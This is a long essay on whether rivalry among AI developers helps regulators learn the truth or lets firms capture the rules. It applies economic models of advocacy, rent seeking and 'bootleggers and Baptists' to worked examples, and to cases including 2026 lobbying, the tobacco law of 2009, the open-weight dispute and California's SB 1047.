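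The model assumes that both experts know the true situation, that almost any situation is possible, and that the regulator knows what each expert wants. It also assumes that the experts know enough about each other's interests to understand how the regulator will combine their answers. No real regulator will know developers' preferences precisely enough to work out directions like these. But the method still works despite occasional mistakes and, when preferences follow the squared-distance pattern, despite secret agreements. Birch and Cedar would both like a laxer rule, but whatever one of them says, the other's best reply pulls the result back, so they could not sustain a joint lie.

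According to an account by the political scientist David Austen-Smith that Battaglini quotes, when the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter emission limits supplied a great deal of information about health and almost none about the economy. Their opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. The House learned about both subjects, although each side's evidence was selective. Rivals may cover different parts of an issue in this way, but neither side's account is necessarily complete.

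### Who looks for the evidence

In all these models the experts already know the facts. In practice, somebody often has to discover the facts first, which takes time and money. A regulator's own staff may not try hard enough to do this. Stephenson observes in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that officials' private incentives to gather information may not match the public's interest in their doing so.

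Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two people arguing opposite sides may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. Their argument assumes that the decision-maker can't see how hard anyone has looked for evidence, so it can only reward people according to the decision that follows.

Suppose the current rule requires quarterly tests. One search has a 50% chance of finding evidence for monthly tests, and another has a 50% chance of finding evidence for yearly tests. The quarterly rule stays if both searches fail, or if both succeed and the findings cancel out. The regulator offers a neutral investigator a bonus if the rule changes, because a bonus for keeping the rule would reward an investigator who never searched.

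An investigator who makes one search earns the bonus half the time. One who makes both also earns it half the time, because exactly one search succeeds that often, so the second search adds work without raising the expected reward. Worse, an investigator who has found evidence for one side would rather not find, or report, any for the other.

If each search instead goes to a separate advocate, who gains only if the rule changes in that advocate's favour, both have a reason to work. When the opponent is also searching, an advocate who searches raises their chance of winning from zero to a quarter. More generally, if a search succeeds with probability p, a second search raises the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus by p(1 − 2p), while an advocate's search raises the chance of winning by p(1 − p), which is always more.

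A regulator doesn't need to pay developers to make their case, because they would already gain from a favourable rule. *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper in this tradition, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues one side. But a regulator that relies on developers' own motives can't choose how strong those motives are.

Suppose each search for evidence costs $1 million. A developer that expects its rival not to search wins half the time, so it will search if a favourable rule is worth more than $2 million to it. If it expects its rival to search too, it wins only a quarter of the time, so the rule has to be worth more than $4 million. A developer with $3 million at stake would therefore search only if it expected its rival not to.

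Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study this problem in a model where experts pay for information that they can later hide. Unlike Dewatripont and Tirole, they don't assume that the decision-maker can commit to paying by results. They find that one expert's efforts can discourage another's, so a decision-maker may do better with a single biased expert even when one with the opposite bias is available. This is probably a minor concern when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. It matters more for the many small facts a testing rule depends on, since none of them may be worth a developer's money to establish.

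### How an informed agency can still be bought

An agency that learns the truth about a firm may not report it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole treat regulation as a relationship among a firm, an agency that may discover the firm's true costs, and Congress, which sets the terms. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can claim to have found none, and the firm may reward it for doing so.

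Suppose Congress believes that a test costs $60 million and the agency finds out that it costs $20 million. If the agency reports this, Congress will require more tests, and Birch will lose $30 million. Birch would be willing to spend up to that much to prevent the report. Instead of a bribe, it could offer a well-paid job to an official who retires next year. Such favours have to be discreet, so they may be worth less to officials than they cost Birch. If they are worth half as much, Congress would have to make honest reporting worth at least $15 million to the agency.

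Alternatively, Congress can reduce how much Birch stands to lose from regulation. Laffont and Tirole conclude that organisations respond to the danger of capture by reducing interest groups' stakes in this way. For a firm whose prices the government controls, this means "low-powered" incentives, under which the government reimburses most of the firm's actual costs. The firm then earns little by hiding how cheaply it can operate, whereas it would earn a lot if it kept every dollar it saved, but it also has less reason to reduce its costs.

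*The politics of government decision-making* also finds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation where the industry knows much more than Congress does. The paper's working-paper summary contrasts this with the theory that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most. Birch wants the agency to hide something, and Congress can't easily tell concealment from honest ignorance. Alder wants the agency to do its job and report what it found.

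This suggests that a rival is most valuable when it has its own evidence. If Alder can show Congress its contract, Birch gains nothing from the agency's silence. But Alder can't prove its complaint if only the agency knows the cost.

### Whether divided industries win less

If these models describe real politics, industries should do worse when their members contradict each other. The evidence is indirect, partly because most studies record who won and not what officials learned.

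Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) is about business as a whole. Smith compared what Congress did with the positions taken from 1953 to 1996 by the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents firms of every kind. Unity brought business no reliable advantage. The issues that united firms tended to be prominent and partisan, and Congress mostly followed public opinion on them. Hart (2003) quotes Smith's finding that such issues "occur only rarely", and adds that most issues concern a few firms or even just one.

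Smith describes how public opinion can restrain an industry even when its firms agree, which weakens any simple claim that united industries win and divided ones lose. But few voters will follow test intervals, so if developers agreed about those, public opinion would not restrain them in this way.

To avoid studying only famous cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of organisations from American lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. From 1999 to 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, then followed each issue for about four years.

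They counted 2,221 important advocates and 214 "sides", meaning sets of people who wanted the same result whether or not they worked together. A typical issue had one side that wanted a change and one that defended existing policy. On most issues little happened, often because the opposing sides fought to a stalemate. Defending the policy already in place was one of the best single predictors of success.

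So a divided industry may produce no decision, and whether the public gains from that depends on existing policy. A stalemate between Alder and Birch gives Birch what it wants if the law requires no tests, but protects quarterly tests if they are already compulsory. The study covers issues that reached Congress much better than those that stayed inside agencies, so it may overstate how often an AGI regulator would face deadlock.

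Baumgartner and colleagues also found very few neutral decision-makers, although all the models above assume one. About 40 per cent of the advocates were themselves government officials. The neutral people they found were mostly agency or technical staff, such as those who estimate what a proposal will cost. This partly eases the problem, because evidence about the cost of a test would probably go to these staff.

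Studies of agencies look at a later stage, when officials have proposed a rule and anyone can comment on it. In *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules* (2007), Amy McKay and Susan Webb Yackee sorted comments on proposed federal rules by what the commenters wanted and compared the balance with the changes that agencies made. Agencies tended to move towards the side that dominated the comments. Competition therefore mattered, but through the balance of comments rather than, as in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, through strong evidence such as a contract, which outweighs any number of letters.

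Firms seem to do well when they share an interest and only outsiders oppose them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) describes a study of comment letters on rules about how companies are run. Final rules cited letters from public companies 70 per cent more often than letters from academics. The companies' letters also led to 0.34 more material changes per letter in the direction they asked for, or about 72 per cent of a standard deviation, and had more influence on rules with greater consequences for governance. The study's explanation is that firms often lobbied to protect their managers rather than their shareholders. Companies may have sent more useful letters, but an official who hears mainly from managers will mostly get the information that managers choose to share.

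Agreement can also be informative. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) cites the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organisations. If Alder and Birch both told the regulator that a test costs $20 million, the regulator would have good reason to believe them, because one of them would be speaking against its own interest. The same claim from Birch and Cedar would be much weaker evidence.

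But rivals sometimes join forces. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* uses interviews about six issues that Congress took up from 1999 to 2002 to examine how lobbyists with conflicting aims choose between fighting and forming a coalition. In its model, lobbyists weigh their duty to their members and their wish to please legislators against the resources they gain by joining forces and avoiding an expensive conflict. If Alder and Birch compromise on twice-yearly tests before the hearing, the regulator may never see the contract or the receipts.

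### When rivalry informs the regulator

The first condition is that the firms have opposed interests in the fact the regulator needs. Alder and Birch may compete for customers and staff and disagree about the interval between tests, yet both want to hide how often their models fail those tests. Suppose four developers all want the regulator to think tests are expensive. The true cost is still $20 million, and the table shows the regulator's estimate when the firms know that cost.

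| Who holds the evidence | Regulator takes it at face value | Sceptical regulator, sure the cost has been measured | Sceptical regulator, one chance in four that nobody has measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch alone | $60 million | $20 million | $34 million |
| Alder and Birch, opposed | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Four firms that all want it to look high | $60 million | $20 million | $34 million |

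The bottom row is the same as the top one because four firms with a shared interest tell the regulator only what one of them would have told it alone.

Each side must also be able to get the evidence. Suppose Alder and Birch measure the cost separately, and each has a 75% chance of succeeding. If both are silent, the regulator can't infer whether the cost is high or low, because Alder would have reported a low cost and Birch a high one, so it estimates $50.5 million. If Birch knows that the cost is $20 million and Alder knows nothing, the regulator ends up further from the truth than if it had heard only from Birch. Rivalry still helps on average, since Alder usually does know. With Alder present, the regulator's estimate is off by $30.5 million a quarter of the time and is otherwise exactly right. Its average error is about $7.6 million, compared with $14 million without Alder.

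The evidence also has to concern the same fact. Alder may test cheaply because it has spent years automating the work. Its contract then proves only what a test costs Alder, and Birch can honestly reply that its own tests cost more.

Finally, the regulator must be able to judge what it receives. Opposed interests reduce how much it needs to know, but somebody still has to notice that a contract leaves out computing costs. The volume of submissions alone can be a problem. Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 260,000 comments on draft rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, and identified lobbying by over 6,000 organisations. Rachel Augustine Potter, whose research the Niskanen Center also reports, finds that agencies sometimes avoid such pressure by proposing complicated rules and allowing little time for comment. That may keep lobbyists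 away, but it also leaves Alder less time to answer Birch.

A capable regulator has some protection even if all the developers want to hide the same fact. Suppose each of the four independently had a 75% chance of measuring the cost. The chance that none of them did is only 1 in 256, so if all four are silent, a sceptical regulator will estimate about $6.8 million. Any developer with receipts for $20 million would then prefer to show them. The four can hide the cost much more easily if they can plausibly say that nobody in the industry has measured it.

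## The case that rivals compete to capture the rules

When Alder produced its contract and proved that a test costs only $20 million, it wanted a rule that its competitors would find harder to meet. On the third view of rivalry, most disagreement among developers is like this. Each firm wants a different favour from the regulator, and the dispute determines which firm captures it. The regulator may learn exactly what a test costs and still write the rule for Alder's benefit.

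### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can hurt its competitors more safely by raising their costs than by selling below cost. If it sells below cost, it loses money immediately and recovers it only if they give up. If their costs rise, they charge more or sell less, and the company gains at once, even if every competitor survives. A regulation can raise competitors' costs, and the company may want it even though its own costs rise too. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm profits if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its average cost.

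Suppose a fourth developer, Dogwood, already employs a large team of testers. Compulsory quarterly tests would cost it $100 million a year. The tests would cost its three competitors a combined $700 million, because they would have to hire testers and delay their releases. Some of their customers would also move to Dogwood, taking $200 million of profit with them. Overall, Dogwood would gain $100 million and its competitors would lose $900 million.

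For the public, the tests are worth having if they prevent more than $800 million in harm. That is their total cost, since the $200 million only moves from some companies to another. Dogwood would support the tests however much harm they prevented, even none, and its competitors would lose $900 million either way. The regulator can therefore learn almost nothing from Dogwood's support or its competitors' opposition about whether the rule is a good one.

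In Stigler's account, established firms wanted regulation to keep newcomers out, whereas Dogwood wants it to weaken existing rivals. This kind of capture could therefore happen even in an industry of four firms that no fifth could afford to join.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few politicians would vote for a rule because it made Dogwood richer. The economist Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules find respectable support. Baptists in the American South thought selling alcohol on Sundays was immoral and campaigned for laws against it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked these laws because they closed their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reason in public and accept a share of the bootleggers' proceeds in private. Yandle thought regulations tend to last when they have both kinds of supporter.

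In the case of quarterly tests, the Baptists might be researchers who fear that a model will help someone build a weapon, and the bootlegger would be Dogwood, though its executives may share that fear. A company can believe in a danger and also profit from a rule against it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive influences the company.

A regulator can probably learn more from the details of what a firm asks for than from trying to judge its sincerity. Baptists and bootleggers both want liquor shops closed on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to raid illegal sellers. If Dogwood supports quarterly tests but opposes publishing the results, or wants a testing standard that only its own software meets, the regulator can ask what those conditions do for safety.

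### What a contest for favours costs

Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), modelled rivals who spend money to win a favour from government. Only one of them can have it, it is worth V to whoever wins, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend. A firm that spends x when total spending is S therefore expects to make Vx/S − x. It will keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

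V(S − x)/S² = 1.

If there are n equal rivals, S is nx. Each then spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

(n − 1)V/n.

Two firms competing for a favour worth $200 million would spend $50 million each, or half its value in total. Four firms would spend $37.5 million each, or three-quarters of its value in total, and each could expect to gain only $12.5 million after that spending.

Tullock's model assumes that somebody always gets the favour, so adding rivals only increases the amount they waste. This looks like strong support for the third view. But rivalry does make capture more likely in a version where the regulator can turn everyone down and the case for doing so carries as much weight as $50 million of lobbying. A single firm would spend $50 million, and the regulator would refuse it half the time. With two firms, each asking for its own favour, the regulator would refuse both about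 37 per cent of the time. With four, it would refuse them all about 30 per cent of the time.

The result reverses if the rivals oppose each other's requests instead of making their own. Gary Becker, in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), argued that competition between pressure groups limits waste. The more wasteful a policy is, the more its losers lose for every dollar the winners gain, and the harder they fight it. Dogwood stands to gain $100 million from quarterly tests, while its three competitors stand to lose $900 million in total. If the competitors act as one and the contest follows Tullock's rule, they will spend $81 million against Dogwood's $9 million, and Dogwood will have a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the competitors stood to lose only $100 million in total, the odds would be even.

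Becker's argument depends on the losers being organised. If the three competitors can't agree to share the cost, each will consider only its own loss of $300 million, and Dogwood's chance of winning will rise to one in four. If the public is too scattered to join the contest, the competitors will defeat quarterly tests that would prevent $5 billion of harm to the public just as often as tests that would prevent none.

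Tullock also counts everything the firms spend as waste, but some of it pays for evidence the regulator can use, such as Alder's contract. And the firms in his model can't agree to stop competing or decide that they would all prefer the same rule.

### What the developers spent in 2026

The developers spend little on federal lobbying compared with these invented sums. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports $1.53 million and $2.11 million for the third quarter, from the companies' own filings. That brings the totals for January to September to $3.75 million for OpenAI and $5.64 million for Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes the chips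 that most developers use, had spent $6.04 million by then, though it uses a different accounting method. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), but it also lobbies on matters other than AI.

These totals can't show how much the firms spent against each other, because lobbying reports list topics but not the positions taken on them. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* mentions export controls, copyright, children's safety, data-centre electricity bills and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors share information. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

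Much more money went into the 2026 congressional elections, where the two sides openly opposed each other. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants Congress to adopt one set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its opponents, including a network called Public First, want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards.

Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by the spring, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists its largest donors: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times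 report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the latest totals as more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These election totals contradict an AI safety campaigner's complaint, quoted by Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation, though the complaint may be roughly true of lobbying.

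The contest was fiercest in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million opposing Bores and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Bores lost by 39 per cent to 35, even though the committee supporting him spent more. The two sides together spent more than $23 million on one party's nomination for one seat, much as Tullock would expect.

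Overall, ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Voters, whom Tullock's model leaves out, also limited the money's effect. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that the two biggest networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, after it became clear how unpopular the industry was.

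This was also not quite a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman gave as an individual, and many of Leading the Future's other donors are investors with stakes in many companies. These investors may care less about which developer wins than about how tightly the government regulates all of them.

### When Philip Morris asked for regulation

American tobacco regulation is a useful test of the third view because an industry leader got a law that its main competitors opposed, and enough time has passed to see the results.

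In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, had supported FDA regulation for years. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, its largest competitors, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act after Philip Morris's leading brand. Limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from a brand they already knew, and new products would need the agency's permission before they went on sale.

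Philip Morris probably had other motives too. In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), a study of the company's internal documents, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that it hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and help it in lawsuits. Health groups, the Baptists in this case, also backed the bill, including the American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

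The public was almost certainly no worse off under the 2009 tobacco law than before it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. The law banned fruit- and sweet-flavoured cigarettes, stopped manufacturers from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild", and let the FDA limit what cigarettes contain.

But the law was weaker than it could have been. It exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour, and stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring manufacturers to remove all the nicotine. If Philip Morris supported the law in exchange for those limits, the public may have been worse off than under an ideal law.

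The ideal law may not have been politically possible, though. In 1998 the big cigarette companies campaigned together against a tougher bill from Senator John McCain, and it failed in the Senate. The later bill passed with the largest company's support. Smoking has fallen a great deal since 2009, but it was already falling, and taxes and e-cigarettes have also contributed, so we can't tell from the trend how much the law achieved. The law was plausibly, at worst, what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, and the split in the industry may have given the public a law it would not otherwise have had.

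### The dispute over open-weight models

AI companies had a similar fight in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American models in some tests and cost roughly 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights so anyone could download and run the model. American officials accused the company of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model.

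The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times account of what followed. White House officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their best models secret, reportedly pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the two companies because they feared the pair would persuade the government and lock in their market position.

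On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Reports conflict on whether OpenAI signed it. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. A few days later, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) counted OpenAI among the letter's supporters.

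Both reports were right when they appeared. The original letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had passed 270 names by 3 August, includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature didn't make clear what it wanted. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models even though it had signed. Publicly, OpenAI asked for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. It stood to gain from less price competition, but it also had reason to fear a government that decides which models companies may offer. Forlini (2026),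 in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI had recently been required to work closely with the government before releasing its latest model.

Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 framework for private governance and joined OpenAI in July 2026, was unusually frank about money when he said that nobody could pay for frontier development if everyone used free models. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports that Ball and OpenAI both said these were not the company's official views. Ball also denied wanting the government to discourage the use of Chinese AI.

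In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called such bans protectionist. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but developers of open models might find them harder to pass, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

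Meta wanted to avoid rules that would favour closed developers. It is building an open AI ecosystem for other companies to use, and it worries that regulation before release would suit large closed developers (정, 2026, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving everyone access to very capable AI would stop a few companies and governments from controlling it (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*).

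Nvidia wanted as many people as possible to run AI models. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* that the spread of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on the company, so users of open models could become more important to its business.

Yandle's story has one bootlegger, but this dispute had bootleggers on both sides. The closed developers had allies who feared biological and cyber attacks, while Nvidia and Meta had allies in universities and start-ups. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026)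 reported that nearly 200 start-ups warned a ban would destroy hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic.

The White House backed down for the time being, and by mid-October it had not put the Chinese developers on the trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If a ban would have done little for security, as Amodei himself argued, then rivalry probably protected the public from a costly favour to the closed developers. Becker would have predicted this, because the ban would have hurt many large, well-organised companies. But the companies that defeated it had no more reason to care about the public interest than those that reportedly wanted it. If the restrictions had been badly needed, Nvidia would still have lost just as many chip sales and would presumably have fought just as hard.

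### Is it capture?

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, began accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture before Kimi K3 appeared. In October 2025 he said that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests. In August Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices, which are notorious for their queues.

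Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a certain level, or apply only to the most capable models.

Size thresholds are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, provided they are high enough and rise as training costs change, but they don't answer the charge that it wants to burden Meta, Google or Moonshot, all of which would exceed them. Dogwood's three competitors are as large as Dogwood, so it would give up nothing by exempting small companies, and the exemption would make its proposal look more generous.

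A rule that hurts open developers more isn't necessarily a favour to closed ones. If open-weight models really are more dangerous, a good test should be harder for them to pass. A burden on open models out of proportion to the extra danger would suggest capture. Whether the burden is disproportionate depends on whether open models help attackers more than defenders, which is disputed. The signatories of Huang's letter thought open models would strengthen defence. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted tests to settle it.

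Kahn defends Anthropic more generally by comparing AI regulation to food safety rules. Restaurant chains probably find those rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and they have more lobbyists, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The rules would still be good if a chain supported them out of self-interest. The comparison makes an AI regulator's job look too easy, though, because the regulator may need a rival developer's help to spot a problem, while food inspectors can see a dirty kitchen on their own.

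## Where developers have taken opposite sides on AI laws

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024, and the large AI developers took several positions on it over the next seven months. Anthropic and OpenAI explained theirs in letters that are now public. The bill is therefore a good case for checking whether developers really disagree about rules, and whether lawmakers learn anything when they do.

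### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model for dangerous abilities and limiting the harm it could do. In the version that Anthropic (2024) commented on that July, the testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could sue a developer whose protocol fell short and seek large penalties, even before anyone was harmed.

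A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and cloud companies had to collect information about customers who bought large amounts of computing power.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic agreed with the bill's aim but said on 23 July that it would not support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might well require the wrong ones. It wanted developers to publish a protocol but decide for themselves what went into it. The state would step in before any harm only if a developer had no protocol, lied about it or failed to follow it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding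 whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a developer with a poor protocol would be more likely to have to pay damages.

Some of what Anthropic wrote came from experience only a developer could have. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's own protocol, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. After two launches, Anthropic considered such a policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It thought a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident, and asked for 15 days instead.

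Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all of its changes, and said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some. Such an offer matters more when most of the industry is hostile. If every developer had been certain to oppose the bill, Wiener would have won none of them over by weakening it, but Anthropic might change sides, so he had a reason to give it some of what it wanted.

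In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with amendments. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August text did |
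|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm to a few cases | Narrowed it considerably, but let the attorney general seek court orders under any part of the bill |
| Make the quality of a protocol count towards liability | Did so |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow more time to report incidents | Kept the short deadline |
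| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Kept them broad |

Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. It said companies like itself could manage the burden of complying. It stopped short of endorsing the bill, though many people read its statement as an endorsement.

Anthropic meant to change the policy and, on Wiener's account, did, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is much harder to say whether the change moved the bill away from the public interest, as the test also requires. The public lost little if Anthropic was right that the state would probably have enforced the wrong precautions, but a lot if an agency could have stopped a reckless developer before an accident. Only experience of enforcing such a law could settle the question, and SB 1047 never became law.

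### The other developers, and some of their employees

On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It said it supported safe development and federal regulation, and it mainly argued that a state was the wrong body to regulate AI. In its view, federal agencies with the right expertise should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and states that tried to build their own expertise would compete for the same few specialists. OpenAI also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

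Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board that would oversee them only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. It gave no figure for the cost of a test, a protocol or an audit. It predicted that companies would leave California, but moving their offices would not have exempted them, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in the state. A developer could have avoided the bill only by keeping its models out of California, which OpenAI also said might happen.

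Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns". Meta worried that the bill might make it responsible for copies of its open-weight models that it could no longer monitor or withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable problem because they kept the weights of their best models secret.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill, although he found it a tough call. He had argued for regulating AI for many years, but he was also suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so his position could reflect either conviction or rivalry. Lawmakers could learn from his support that the head of another affected company was willing to comply, but not what compliance would involve.

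Some employees disagreed with their own companies. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. Employees can know things that no company would volunteer and that a rival usually can't supply, such as which tests a team cut short before a launch. Whistleblower protections make it safer for them to speak, but Anthropic had asked lawmakers to narrow those protections, even though it was the developer most favourable to regulation apart from Musk's xAI.

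Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one used for something risky might be just as dangerous. He also disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating technology that affects national security. The company wanted a veto, but there is little evidence that OpenAI's letter caused it. Newsom publicly rejected OpenAI's main argument, and several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also asked for a veto.

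### What the quarrel told lawmakers

Much of what the developers wrote was already public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published safety frameworks, and 16 companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. Lawmakers could therefore find out that such plans were possible without developers arguing with each other.

A united industry probably would not have told lawmakers that a company covered by the bill thought it could comply. A joint statement would probably also have left out Anthropic's complaint that some developers still had no safety policy, that others had vague ones, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic didn't name anyone, but a competitor has a reason to mention problems like these, which a trade association has a reason to leave out.

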